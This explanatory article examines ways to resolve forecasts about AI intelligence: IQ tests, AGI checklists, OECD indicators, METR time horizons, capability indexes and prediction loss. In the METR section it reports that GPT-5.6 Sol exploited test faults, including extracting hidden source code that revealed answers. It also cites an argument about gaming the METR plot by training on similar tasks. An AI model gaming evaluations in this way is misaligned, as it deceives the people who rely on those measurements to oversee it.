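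The obvious explanation for such a gap is that models have trained on the Mensa puzzles, which have been online for years. The private questions may also be harder. A resolver should prefer them either way, but a score of 136 is only as reliable as the private test's norms, which must come from people who took it under the same conditions. Small differences in score also mean little. Mensa Norway spreads 60 points over 35 puzzles, so on a similar test the six points between GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 Fable would be about three puzzles.

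A model can also score much higher on one version of a test than on another. In June 2025, Tracking AI listed o3 at 133 when it received the puzzles in words and at 86 when it had to look at the pictures. That weakness has since disappeared, at least on this kind of puzzle, as the version of GPT-5.6 that reads images also scored 136. ETtoday notes that an IQ test leaves out factual accuracy, tool use and planning for long tasks, so weaknesses in those areas would not show up.

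This matters less when the test-taker is human, because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who does well on pattern puzzles usually has a large vocabulary and can probably remember what happened yesterday, so 25 minutes of puzzles can stand in for intelligence. A machine can excel at the puzzles without having the other abilities. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford researcher on technology and law, called using human measures for AI "comparing apples with oranges" in an article that Kowatek reposted. According to Best of AI, a news digest, critics see a model's high score more as evidence of the test's limits than of the model's abilities.

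A rival site, AI IQ, aims for a broader measure by averaging a model's results over four dimensions. In May 2026, it put GPT-5.5 near 136 and GPT-5.4 at about 131 (VentureBeat, 2026). Tracking AI had given the Pro version of GPT-5.4 a 150. A forecast that AI would reach an IQ of 140 by mid-2026 would therefore have been right on the public test but wrong on the private test and on AI IQ's average.

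### A standard deviation a year

In 2025, Sam Altman said that AI gains one standard deviation of IQ each year, though he disowned the remark as he made it. It has described results on the public test surprisingly well. The best score rose from about 120 to 135 and then to 145 or 150, a gain of 10 to 15 points a year, and one standard deviation is 15. But leaked questions are most likely to affect these scores, and the latest have reached the top of the test. The private scores fit less well, since they stayed at or below 130 for a year and then jumped to 136.

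Altman's pace also helps show how large Son's number is. Starting from 136 in 2026 and adding 15 points, or one standard deviation, a year, AI would reach 195 in about 2030, after which there would be no people left to rank it against. If the scale somehow continued, AI would reach 10,000 in about 2680. Over the 30 years that Son allowed, Altman's pace would add 450 points, while Son's machine would have to gain 9,900 points over the average human, a rate 22 times as fast.

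### A checklist of ten abilities

Psychologists who want more than a single puzzle score test several abilities separately, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to machines. Gary Marcus, who dismissed "10,000 times smarter" as a vibe, is one of its co-authors. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities based on a century of data on which test scores rise and fall together. Each of the ten abilities contributes up to 10% of an "AGI score" and is divided into smaller skills. Reasoning, for example, consists of deduction (2%), induction (4%), understanding other minds (2%), planning (1%) and adapting to unstated rules (1%).

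| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
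| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

A single IQ score would hide how uneven GPT-5's results are. The model got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a profile that would be very strange in a person. GPT-5 is also well over a year old, so its 57% score doesn't indicate how the models of late 2026 would do.

A resolver who accepts this definition of "human" could use the score to decide whether a machine equals a human. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered every ability on the list, which is more than a college degree implies, so a machine could score below 100% and still outdo most adults. They supply tasks and examples instead of a fixed set of questions, and leave the grading to people. This makes it harder for companies to train on the test, but two honest resolvers could arrive at different totals.

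The total also depends on how the resolver combines the ability scores. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they concede that other weights could be reasonable. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but 0% for long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. A resolver who took that comparison literally would score each model by its weakest ability, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero.

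Human test scores can't settle any forecast that machines will become some number of times more intelligent. GPT-5 earned 2.1 times as many points as GPT-4 on the checklist, but the checklist only measures abilities up to the level of an educated adult. A machine that barely matches that adult and a machine that surpasses all of humanity both score 100%.

### Scales that count how many people succeed

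Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose scales that continue past the ordinary adult. They have 18 of them, for abilities and kinds of knowledge, and each grades questions by how few people in the world could answer them:

level = −log(*p*)

where *p* is the share of the world's population that would succeed and, to begin with, the logarithm is to base 10. A question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, one that only a person in a hundred can answer is at level 2, and so on. A machine's level is then that of the hardest questions it can still reliably answer.

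Romero and colleagues describe these as ratio scales, with some justification. Level 0 has a natural meaning, a question that everybody can answer, and changing the base of the logarithm changes only the unit, so "twice the level" stays true in any base. But the largest possible multiple is small. A question that half of all people can answer is at level 0.30, and a question that only one living person can answer is at level 9.9, which is 33 times as high. Nothing on this scale can be at 10,000 times the typical person's level. The multiple of 33 also depends on the formula. The paper also uses an older formula that adds half a level to every question, which moves the zero and reduces the multiple to 13.

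A resolver could instead treat the multiple as a measure of rarity, so that a machine "10,000 times smarter" than humans can solve problems that only one person in 10,000 can solve. That is level 4, or an IQ of about 156. This standard is checkable, but about 800,000 people already meet it, and nobody thinks of them as 10,000 times smarter than everyone else. The result would also vary greatly with the choice of test, since an IQ of 136 corresponds to one person in 120 and an IQ of 150 to one in 2,300.

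The approach is better suited to deciding whether a machine equals a human. It replaces "human level" with a stated share of a stated population, separately for each ability, so a resolver could find that a system matches the top tenth of people in reasoning and the top thousandth in knowledge. Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues took results from existing tests, including the international school surveys PISA and TIMSS, and asked language models to estimate how all of humanity would do.

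To check the method, the researchers had language models predict a full sample's success rate on each question from the rate in one subgroup, such as women or younger people. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, but 12 to 16 points on TIMSS. The TIMSS predictions correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroups' unadjusted rates correlated with the true rates at about 0.83, so the models seem to have made the TIMSS estimates worse.

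The steps between levels are also uneven. The scales were designed so that each step up would divide the number of people who succeed by ten. The fitted figure was about 32 for volume (the amount of material in a question) and close to 1 for comprehension, where questions rated as harder were hardly any harder for people. A resolver therefore couldn't yet treat level 3 in one ability as equal to level 3 in another.

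### The OECD's five levels

Governments may prefer a yardstick from an official body. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has published trial versions of nine AI Capability Indicators. More than 50 experts helped to develop them over five years. The indicators cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, memory and learning, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Each has five levels, with full human equivalence at the top, and the experts placed the AI of the time at level 2 or 3.

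Each level is a written description that experts match to the available evidence. On the social scale, for instance, a system at level 4 can attract a waiter's attention or decide when to interrupt a group. The OECD put ChatGPT 4o at level 2 because it had no body, no sense of identity and little social perception. Its ratings of language models cover that generation and are out of date, but a resolver could apply the same descriptions to newer systems.

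Experts could use the indicators to settle a claim that a machine equals humans, but some of the descriptions exceed human ability. Level 5 in language includes learning any language "on the fly from small datasets", and level 5 in social interaction requires "unlimited, adaptive social memory". No human has either ability. A strict resolver would have to fail a machine for lacking abilities that people also lack, and a lenient one would have to decide which words to ignore. The indicators can't settle a claim that a machine is several times as intelligent as a person, because the levels give only an order and end at human equivalence.

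The OECD's indicators and the AGI score also differ on whether physical skills count. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave them out because they want to measure minds, while two of the OECD's nine scales are about robots. Son's chip in a shoe could in principle reach an AGI score of 100%, but without hands it would stay at the bottom of the OECD's manipulation scale however intelligent it became.

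## Length of task as the yardstick

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. Exams and expert checklists stop at human level, but tasks can take anywhere from seconds to years. Time also has a true zero, which makes ratios meaningful, so "10,000 times smarter" can be read as a definite claim that the machine can complete tasks 10,000 times as long.

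### From a set of tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest are 66 single steps of software work that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, for example, takes about nine minutes. The last seven come from RE-Bench, a set of research problems in machine learning, and all count as eight hours long.

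METR first timed people on the tasks, gathering more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours, mostly from professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task is two hours long. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. On RE-Bench, where people can always improve their answers, a machine passes if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours.

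Each AI model then attempts every task about eight times, with tools for running code, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* (ln *h* − ln *t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is Rasch's formula with a slope added, where ability is the logarithm of the horizon and difficulty is the logarithm of human working time. METR measures difficulty by timing people rather than estimating it from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

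Suppose a model makes the same number of attempts at each of three task lengths and succeeds at the rates in the middle column. No curve of this shape passes through all three points, so the fit uses the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed results most probable, which are 143 minutes and 1.01.

| Length of task | Observed success | Success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 83% |
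| 2 hours | 60% | 54% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 23% |

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate:

*t* = *h* (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

For an 80% success rate, the term in brackets is one quarter, so the hypothetical model's horizon drops from 143 minutes to 36. For 99%, the horizon is a minute and a half.

A model with a 50% horizon of a given length may always succeed at some tasks of that length and always fail at others. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

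### The trend and its latest figures

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. By 2025 the company's o3 had reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. The 95% confidence interval ran from 166 to 240 days.

METR has since enlarged the suite. The January 2026 version, which METR (2026) calls Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, at 196 days. Counting only models released since 2023, it came out at 131 days (107 to 161), and since 2024 at 89 days. METR then corrected a statistical mistake in March. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which read METR's data file in October 2026, gives 129 days for the period since 2023, with an interval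 of 104 to 158. The same file has these horizons for recent models, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
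| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

METR computes the intervals by randomly resampling the tasks and attempts thousands of times and refitting the curve each time, so the intervals show how much a horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite.

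The most recent update came on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, while the models remained weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding.

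### Turning multiples into months

Task length is useful to a resolver because ratios of time pass Suppes's test, which ratios of IQ points fail. It also covers a very wide range of ability. Kwa and colleagues wanted to compare models as different as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7. An ordinary benchmark cannot usefully compare them if GPT-2 scores nearly zero or Claude 3.7 scores nearly full marks.

If horizons double at a steady rate, any multiple can be converted into a waiting time by counting the doublings. A tenfold rise takes about 3.3 doublings, because 2 to the power 3.3 is about 10, and a ten-thousandfold rise takes about 13.3.

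| Multiple | Doublings | At 7 months each | At 129 days each | At 89 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 23 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 70 months | 42 months | 29 months |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 93 months | 56 months | 39 months |

So a ten-thousandfold rise in task length takes nearly eight years on the 2025 paper's trend, under five on the trend since 2023 and a little over three on the trend since 2024. Task length has already risen by more than that, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 17.4 hours for Mythos Preview in 2026, a factor of about 31,000. Few people would say that Mythos Preview is 31,000 times as intelligent as GPT-2, though most would find it hard to say what the right number is.

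The time horizon works best for resolving forecasts of a growth rate, because these compare AI with earlier AI. Musk's "10 times better per year" corresponds to a doubling time of 110 days, which is inside METR's interval for the period since 2023. A resolver who accepted the time horizon as the yardstick would have to call his rate about right so far.

The verdict is less secure if the resolver compares two particular models. GPT-4's November 2023 version and Claude Opus 4.5 came out about two years apart, so Musk's rate implies a ratio of about 100. On METR's original suite, their horizons were 8.5 and 289 minutes, a ratio of 34. On the January 2026 suite, they were 3.6 and 320 minutes, a ratio of 89. The models were the same in both cases, but the ratio more than doubled after METR changed some of the tasks and the software that runs them.

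METR has never presented such ratios as precise. According to a METR (2026) post on the method's limitations, one of the paper's main authors thinks it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, since the slope of the trend would be much the same. That is fair for estimating a slope, but the difference matters a good deal to anyone resolving a multiple, because the factor of 31,000 becomes 125,000 at half a second and 21,000 at three seconds.

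### A horizon for people

To test a claim that an AI is "smarter than humans" by task length, a resolver has to divide the AI's time horizon by a human one. METR uses people to time the tasks, so the resolver has to find the human horizon some other way.

One way to estimate a human time horizon is to fit a curve to people's successes and failures, as is done for models. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 human attempts (51%) succeeded, so the human horizon would presumably fall somewhere in the middle of the suite. But METR did not set out to test the people, and it says they often failed for irrelevant reasons. A model might beat the human horizon mainly because people sometimes get frustrated and quit.

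A better way is to fix a time limit. A task's length is the time that successful people typically take, so a skilled person with eight hours has roughly an even chance of finishing an eight-hour task, if we ignore people who would never finish it. The human horizon is then the working time that the resolver allows, and the choice has large consequences. The table starts from Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours in April 2026 and extends two of the trends, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

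| Time allowed to the person | Horizon of a machine "10,000 times smarter" | Reached at 129 days per doubling | Reached at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working day (8 hours) | 40 working years | 2030 | 2033 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 10,000 working years | 2033 | 2038 |
| A career (80,000 hours) | 400,000 working years | 2035 | 2041 |

These dates are extrapolations, not predictions, since nobody knows whether the trend will hold for another 25 doublings. They show that the choice of time limit can shift the answer by five years or more, even when everyone agrees on what the machines can do.

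The middle column has a worse problem, because nobody can time a person on a job of 10,000 working years. A job that occupies 10,000 people for a year doesn't count if the work divides easily. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The parts of a long task have to depend on each other, as in debugging a complex system where each repair exposes new faults. Most human projects that last months also involve other people, but every task in METR's original suite is self-contained. In its post on limitations, METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon would be able to replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who works entirely alone, and concludes that there is no right answer.

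The scale also doesn't cover problems that people can't solve, because those problems have no human working time. A machine that matched people at jobs of every length would have an infinite horizon without being any smarter than they are. METR's author accepts that there is "a good argument" for an infinite horizon at AGI, and infers that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially. If so, a machine could pass the 10,000-fold mark before it reached ordinary human competence.

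A human horizon is more useful for deciding whether a machine has caught up. For example, a resolver could ask whether AI completes half of the software projects that take a skilled person a working year. This condition is demanding, but testing it doesn't require tasks that nobody has ever done. If the horizon keeps doubling every 129 days, AI would meet the condition in 2028.

The resolver would still have to specify whose working time measures the task. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the maintainers of METR's own code on a small set of real repairs. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long because they didn't know the code. The models performed as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If the same gap held across the suite, a 12-hour horizon based on contractors' times would be between 40 minutes and two and a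 half hours based on maintainers' times. METR advises readers to picture a new hire or a freelancer, a much lower standard than the expert most forecasts suggest.

### Which success rate, and which work

Which of two machines is ahead can depend on the success rate used to measure their horizons. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 1.9 times as long as Gemini 3.1 Pro's at 50%, but Gemini's is 1.3 times as long as Claude's at 80%. The intervals overlap so widely that either lead could be due to chance, but a resolver who needs a single number still has to choose one success rate.

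An employer would probably want a success rate well above 80%. According to METR's post on limitations, some jobs are worth automating only at 98% or more, and nobody can yet estimate 99% horizons. Estimating them would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost none broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

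METR's main reply is that the trend hardly depends on the success rate. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but they doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 for 50% horizons. A resolver can therefore use either success rate to say how fast AI is improving, as long as they use the same one at the start and end of the period. This doesn't help when comparing a machine with a person, because that comparison also depends on how long the horizon is.

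The kind of work makes a bigger difference. METR's tasks are nearly all software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When it applied the method to other fields, horizons for mathematics were similar, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. The post on limitations puts the coffee-making horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at about two minutes. METR again replies that the trends look similar across fields even though the levels differ. That helps somewhat if a resolver is checking a growth rate, but not with Wang's "in every field", which would depend on the shortest horizon.

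Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. Kwa and colleagues rated them for 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or a situation that changes during the work. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered success rates by about eight percentage points. Success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, but this evidence doesn't cover work as messy as research.

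METR's November 2026 update went further in that direction. It had models design new tests of AI for its researchers to use, and the researchers judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Earlier suites left out this sort of work because a program can't mark it, which also makes it harder for AI companies to train models to do it.

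### Length mixed with expertise

Long tasks in METR's suite tend to require expertise as well as time, so a longer horizon may reflect more knowledge, more staying power or both. Rewriting a trading program to run 30 times faster on a graphics chip takes about eight hours, but most people could never do it, even if they had the patience to copy out addresses for that long. A resolver who reads "twice the horizon" as "can keep going for twice as long" is assuming that the longer tasks are no harder.

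There is good evidence that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take half an hour, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

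METR's assignment of tasks to contractors may also distort the scale. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, they finished sooner than an average contractor would have, and the long tasks look shorter than they should. In the reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) says that this bias could change the doubling time and asks METR for the data to test it. Counting failed human attempts as evidence that a task is long raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tested.

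METR had answered a similar worry in January by noting that its tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even errors that grow with length should not change the doubling time much. A rough calculation supports this. If the longest tasks were really three times as long as METR thinks, the range would grow from 13.3 doublings to 14.9, or 12%. But the same error would matter more for the recent speed-up, which rests on fewer doublings and mostly on long tasks. METR's author reports that a colleague, Tom Cunningham, raised this concern, noting that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

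### Too few long tasks for the models of 2026

METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take eight hours or more. The other 26 have estimated lengths. METR (2026) found, in a post on its modelling assumptions, that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. No task is longer than 30 hours, and according to Metavert only five take 16 hours or more.

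A handful of tasks can therefore move a leading model's horizon by hours. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to a little over seven, almost entirely because of a few RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at that type of problem. *How to game the METR plot* counts six tasks between two and four hours long in the original suite, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and argues that a company could lengthen its model's horizon by training on such contests.

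The fitted curve can give counterintuitive results at the edge of the data. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Without failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper, so it crossed 50% sooner. The 80% horizon nearly doubled. METR concludes that reasonable alternatives mostly stay inside its published intervals, which is true, but those intervals are very wide.

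When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it put a notice on its page: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." METR's estimate for an early version of the model was 17.4 hours, which is above that limit. A resolver can safely say that this version had a long horizon and that METR had too few tasks to measure it reliably.

Cheating made the next measurement less reliable. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR does not consider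 any of the three robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, so the choice of how to count cheating could by itself determine whether a forecast of "ten times better" is judged true or false.

Forecasts stated in hours from the start have the same problem. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon that anyone would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. Her middle guess was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that by March she thought this much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Her forecast specifies both the quantity and the unit, but the interval she quotes for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes all three numbers in her forecast.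 To resolve the forecast with any confidence, METR will need enough of its new, longer tasks to distinguish a 24-hour horizon from a 40-hour one.

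## Benchmark indexes, prediction loss and training compute

METR ran short of long tasks as AI models improved, and most tests of AI become too easy in the same way. Once the leading models get nearly full marks, their scores are too close together to show which is better. Comparing the AI of 2035 with the AI of 2024 requires a measurement that works for both. Researchers have tried combining many benchmarks into one score, measuring how well a model predicts text, and counting the computation used to train it.

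### One score from many benchmarks

A *capability index* is one number per AI model, fitted statistically to the model's results on many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI publishes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, developed the method with data on around 200 models and 40 benchmarks. They assume that a single number, *C*, describes each model's capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. As in item response theory, an S-shaped curve links these numbers to *s*, the share of the benchmark that a model gets right:

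ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *a* (*C* − *D*)

On multiple-choice benchmarks, the curve starts at the score expected from guessing, such as 25% with four options. A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to the known scores.

The method can compare models that were never evaluated on the same benchmark. Suppose an old model scores 27% on an old benchmark and a new model scores 73% on a new one. A third model, released between them, was evaluated on both and scored 73% on the old benchmark and 27% on the new one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, the third model is 20 points above the old model and 20 points below the new one, so the new model is 40 points above the old. The curve also predicts that the new model would score about 95% on the old benchmark and the old model about 5% on the new one.

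As with Rasch's abilities, the zero of the scale is arbitrary, and so is the unit. On the scale in Ho and colleagues' paper, the leading models improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the public index, GPT-4.5 scores 137 and GPT-5 scores 150, a gap of 13 points. Epoch AI gives error ranges for nearly all its scores, but not for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 or GPT-5's 150, presumably because those scores define the scale.

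A score of 150 on Epoch AI's index does not mean 1.5 times the capability of a score of 100, because the index's zero point is arbitrary. Baichuan2-13B, a small Chinese model from 2023, scores 100. If Epoch AI had instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0 and GPT-5 at 100, the index would fit the benchmark results exactly as well, but Baichuan2-13B would score −149. Dividing the scores would then make GPT-5 minus two-thirds times as capable as Baichuan2-13B, which is meaningless.

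Ratios of gaps between scores are meaningful, as they are for temperatures. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 7 points above GPT-3.5, and GPT-5 scores 24 points above GPT-4, so the second step was about 3.4 times as large as the first. That multiple is imprecise, since the error range for GPT-4 alone runs from 115 to 133. The index also scores only AI models, so a resolver checking "smarter than humans" would first have to get people to take a good share of the benchmarks.

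### The leading scores and the speed-up of 2024

At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led Epoch AI's public index with 154.0, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 152.9 and GPT-5.2 with 152.0. The error ranges for Gemini 3 Pro (151.5 to 158.4) and GPT-5.2 (149.0 to 157.0) mostly overlap, so the order of the leaders was uncertain.

Newer scores come from Anthropic, which keeps its own version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, a page in an unofficial digest of an Anthropic model card, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Scores for older models are close, though. GPT-4.5 scores 137 on both indexes, and o3 scores 147 on Epoch AI's and 149 on Anthropic's.

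The latest figures on Anthropic's index appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the released models with 179.4, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 177.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 176.4. An unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 scores 186.3. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public versions, which could explain some of Fable's three-point lead over Astra. Outsiders can't rerun the internal benchmarks, so anyone using the index to resolve a claim would be relying on Anthropic to score its own models.

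Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. "Progress nearly doubled in speed" is a ratio of gaps between scores, so it passes the test that "150 is 1.5 times 100" fails. A resolver can therefore use an index to settle a forecast that AI progress will double in speed. The wait might be short, because in simulations Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a twofold speed-up within two to three months.

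It is less clear what sped up in 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Developers create them largely through *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. METR's time horizons also accelerated, by 40% in October 2024. But developers train their models to do well on the kinds of task that both measures use, so the agreement could partly reflect that training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* partly supports this suspicion. One of its four metrics, based on an unusual machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

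The speed-up may also have been limited to one company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of notes, argues that only OpenAI's models accelerated in 2024, when they dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling of pace in late 2025. If this argument is right, each company sped up once, perhaps for the same reason, and a resolver who saw the best score's rate of improvement double twice should not conclude that the whole field had become four times as fast.

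### How loss measures prediction

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called *pretraining*. The text is split into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Prediction loss*, measured before any later training, is how badly the model predicts text it did not train on, so lower is better.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like" and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The tester looks up the probability that it gave to "chocolate", does the same for the other tokens, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. This average is the loss, also known as log-perplexity. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the *perplexity*. With invented probabilities for two models, the sum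 works out like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "really" | 10% | 20% |
| Probability of "like" | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of "chocolate" | 2% | 8% |
| Loss | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| Perplexity | 10 | 5 |

A perplexity of 10 means that Model A's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Model B has half Model A's perplexity but 70% of its loss, and it assigns the three words together eight times the probability, 0.8% against 0.1%.

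Loss has a true zero, perfect prediction, so ratios of loss are meaningful, unlike ratios of index scores. But they still don't yield a single multiple of intelligence. OpenAI's o3 has a loss of 0.902 on the company's test text, and GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761, so Astra is 1.2 times as good by the ratio of their losses. Astra assigns each token about 15% more probability on average, and these gains multiply as the text gets longer. It assigns a typical passage of 65 tokens, a few lines of code, about 10,000 times the probability that o3 does. A resolver could therefore reach Son's figure of 10,000 with two models released some 19 months apart, just by choosing the length of the passage.

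A loss of zero is also impossible, because nobody can predict every token of a program whose writer was free to name a variable "total" or "sum". Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's text. If it were 0.6, the drop from 0.902 to 0.761 would have removed nearly half of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.3, the drop would have removed less than a quarter.

### Why laboratories' losses don't compare

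Each developer has its own *tokenizer*, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose a third model gives the three words in the example the same combined probability as Model A, one in a thousand, but its tokenizer splits "chocolate" in two. The same total loss is then divided by four tokens instead of three. The third model's loss per token is 1.73 instead of 2.30, and its perplexity is 5.6 instead of 10, although it predicts the words no better than Model A.

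According to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Comparing loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look better at prediction than they are. Testers can correct for this, for instance by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, and Davidmanheim notes that several people at OpenAI were quick to say so. The problem can also arise within one company's figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, passes on a concern that OpenAI may not have adjusted for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o.

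Differences in the test text are harder to correct for. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that OpenAI measures loss on text from its own codebase. Anthropic uses its own data and its own units. Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but that doesn't make Fable three times as good at prediction. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

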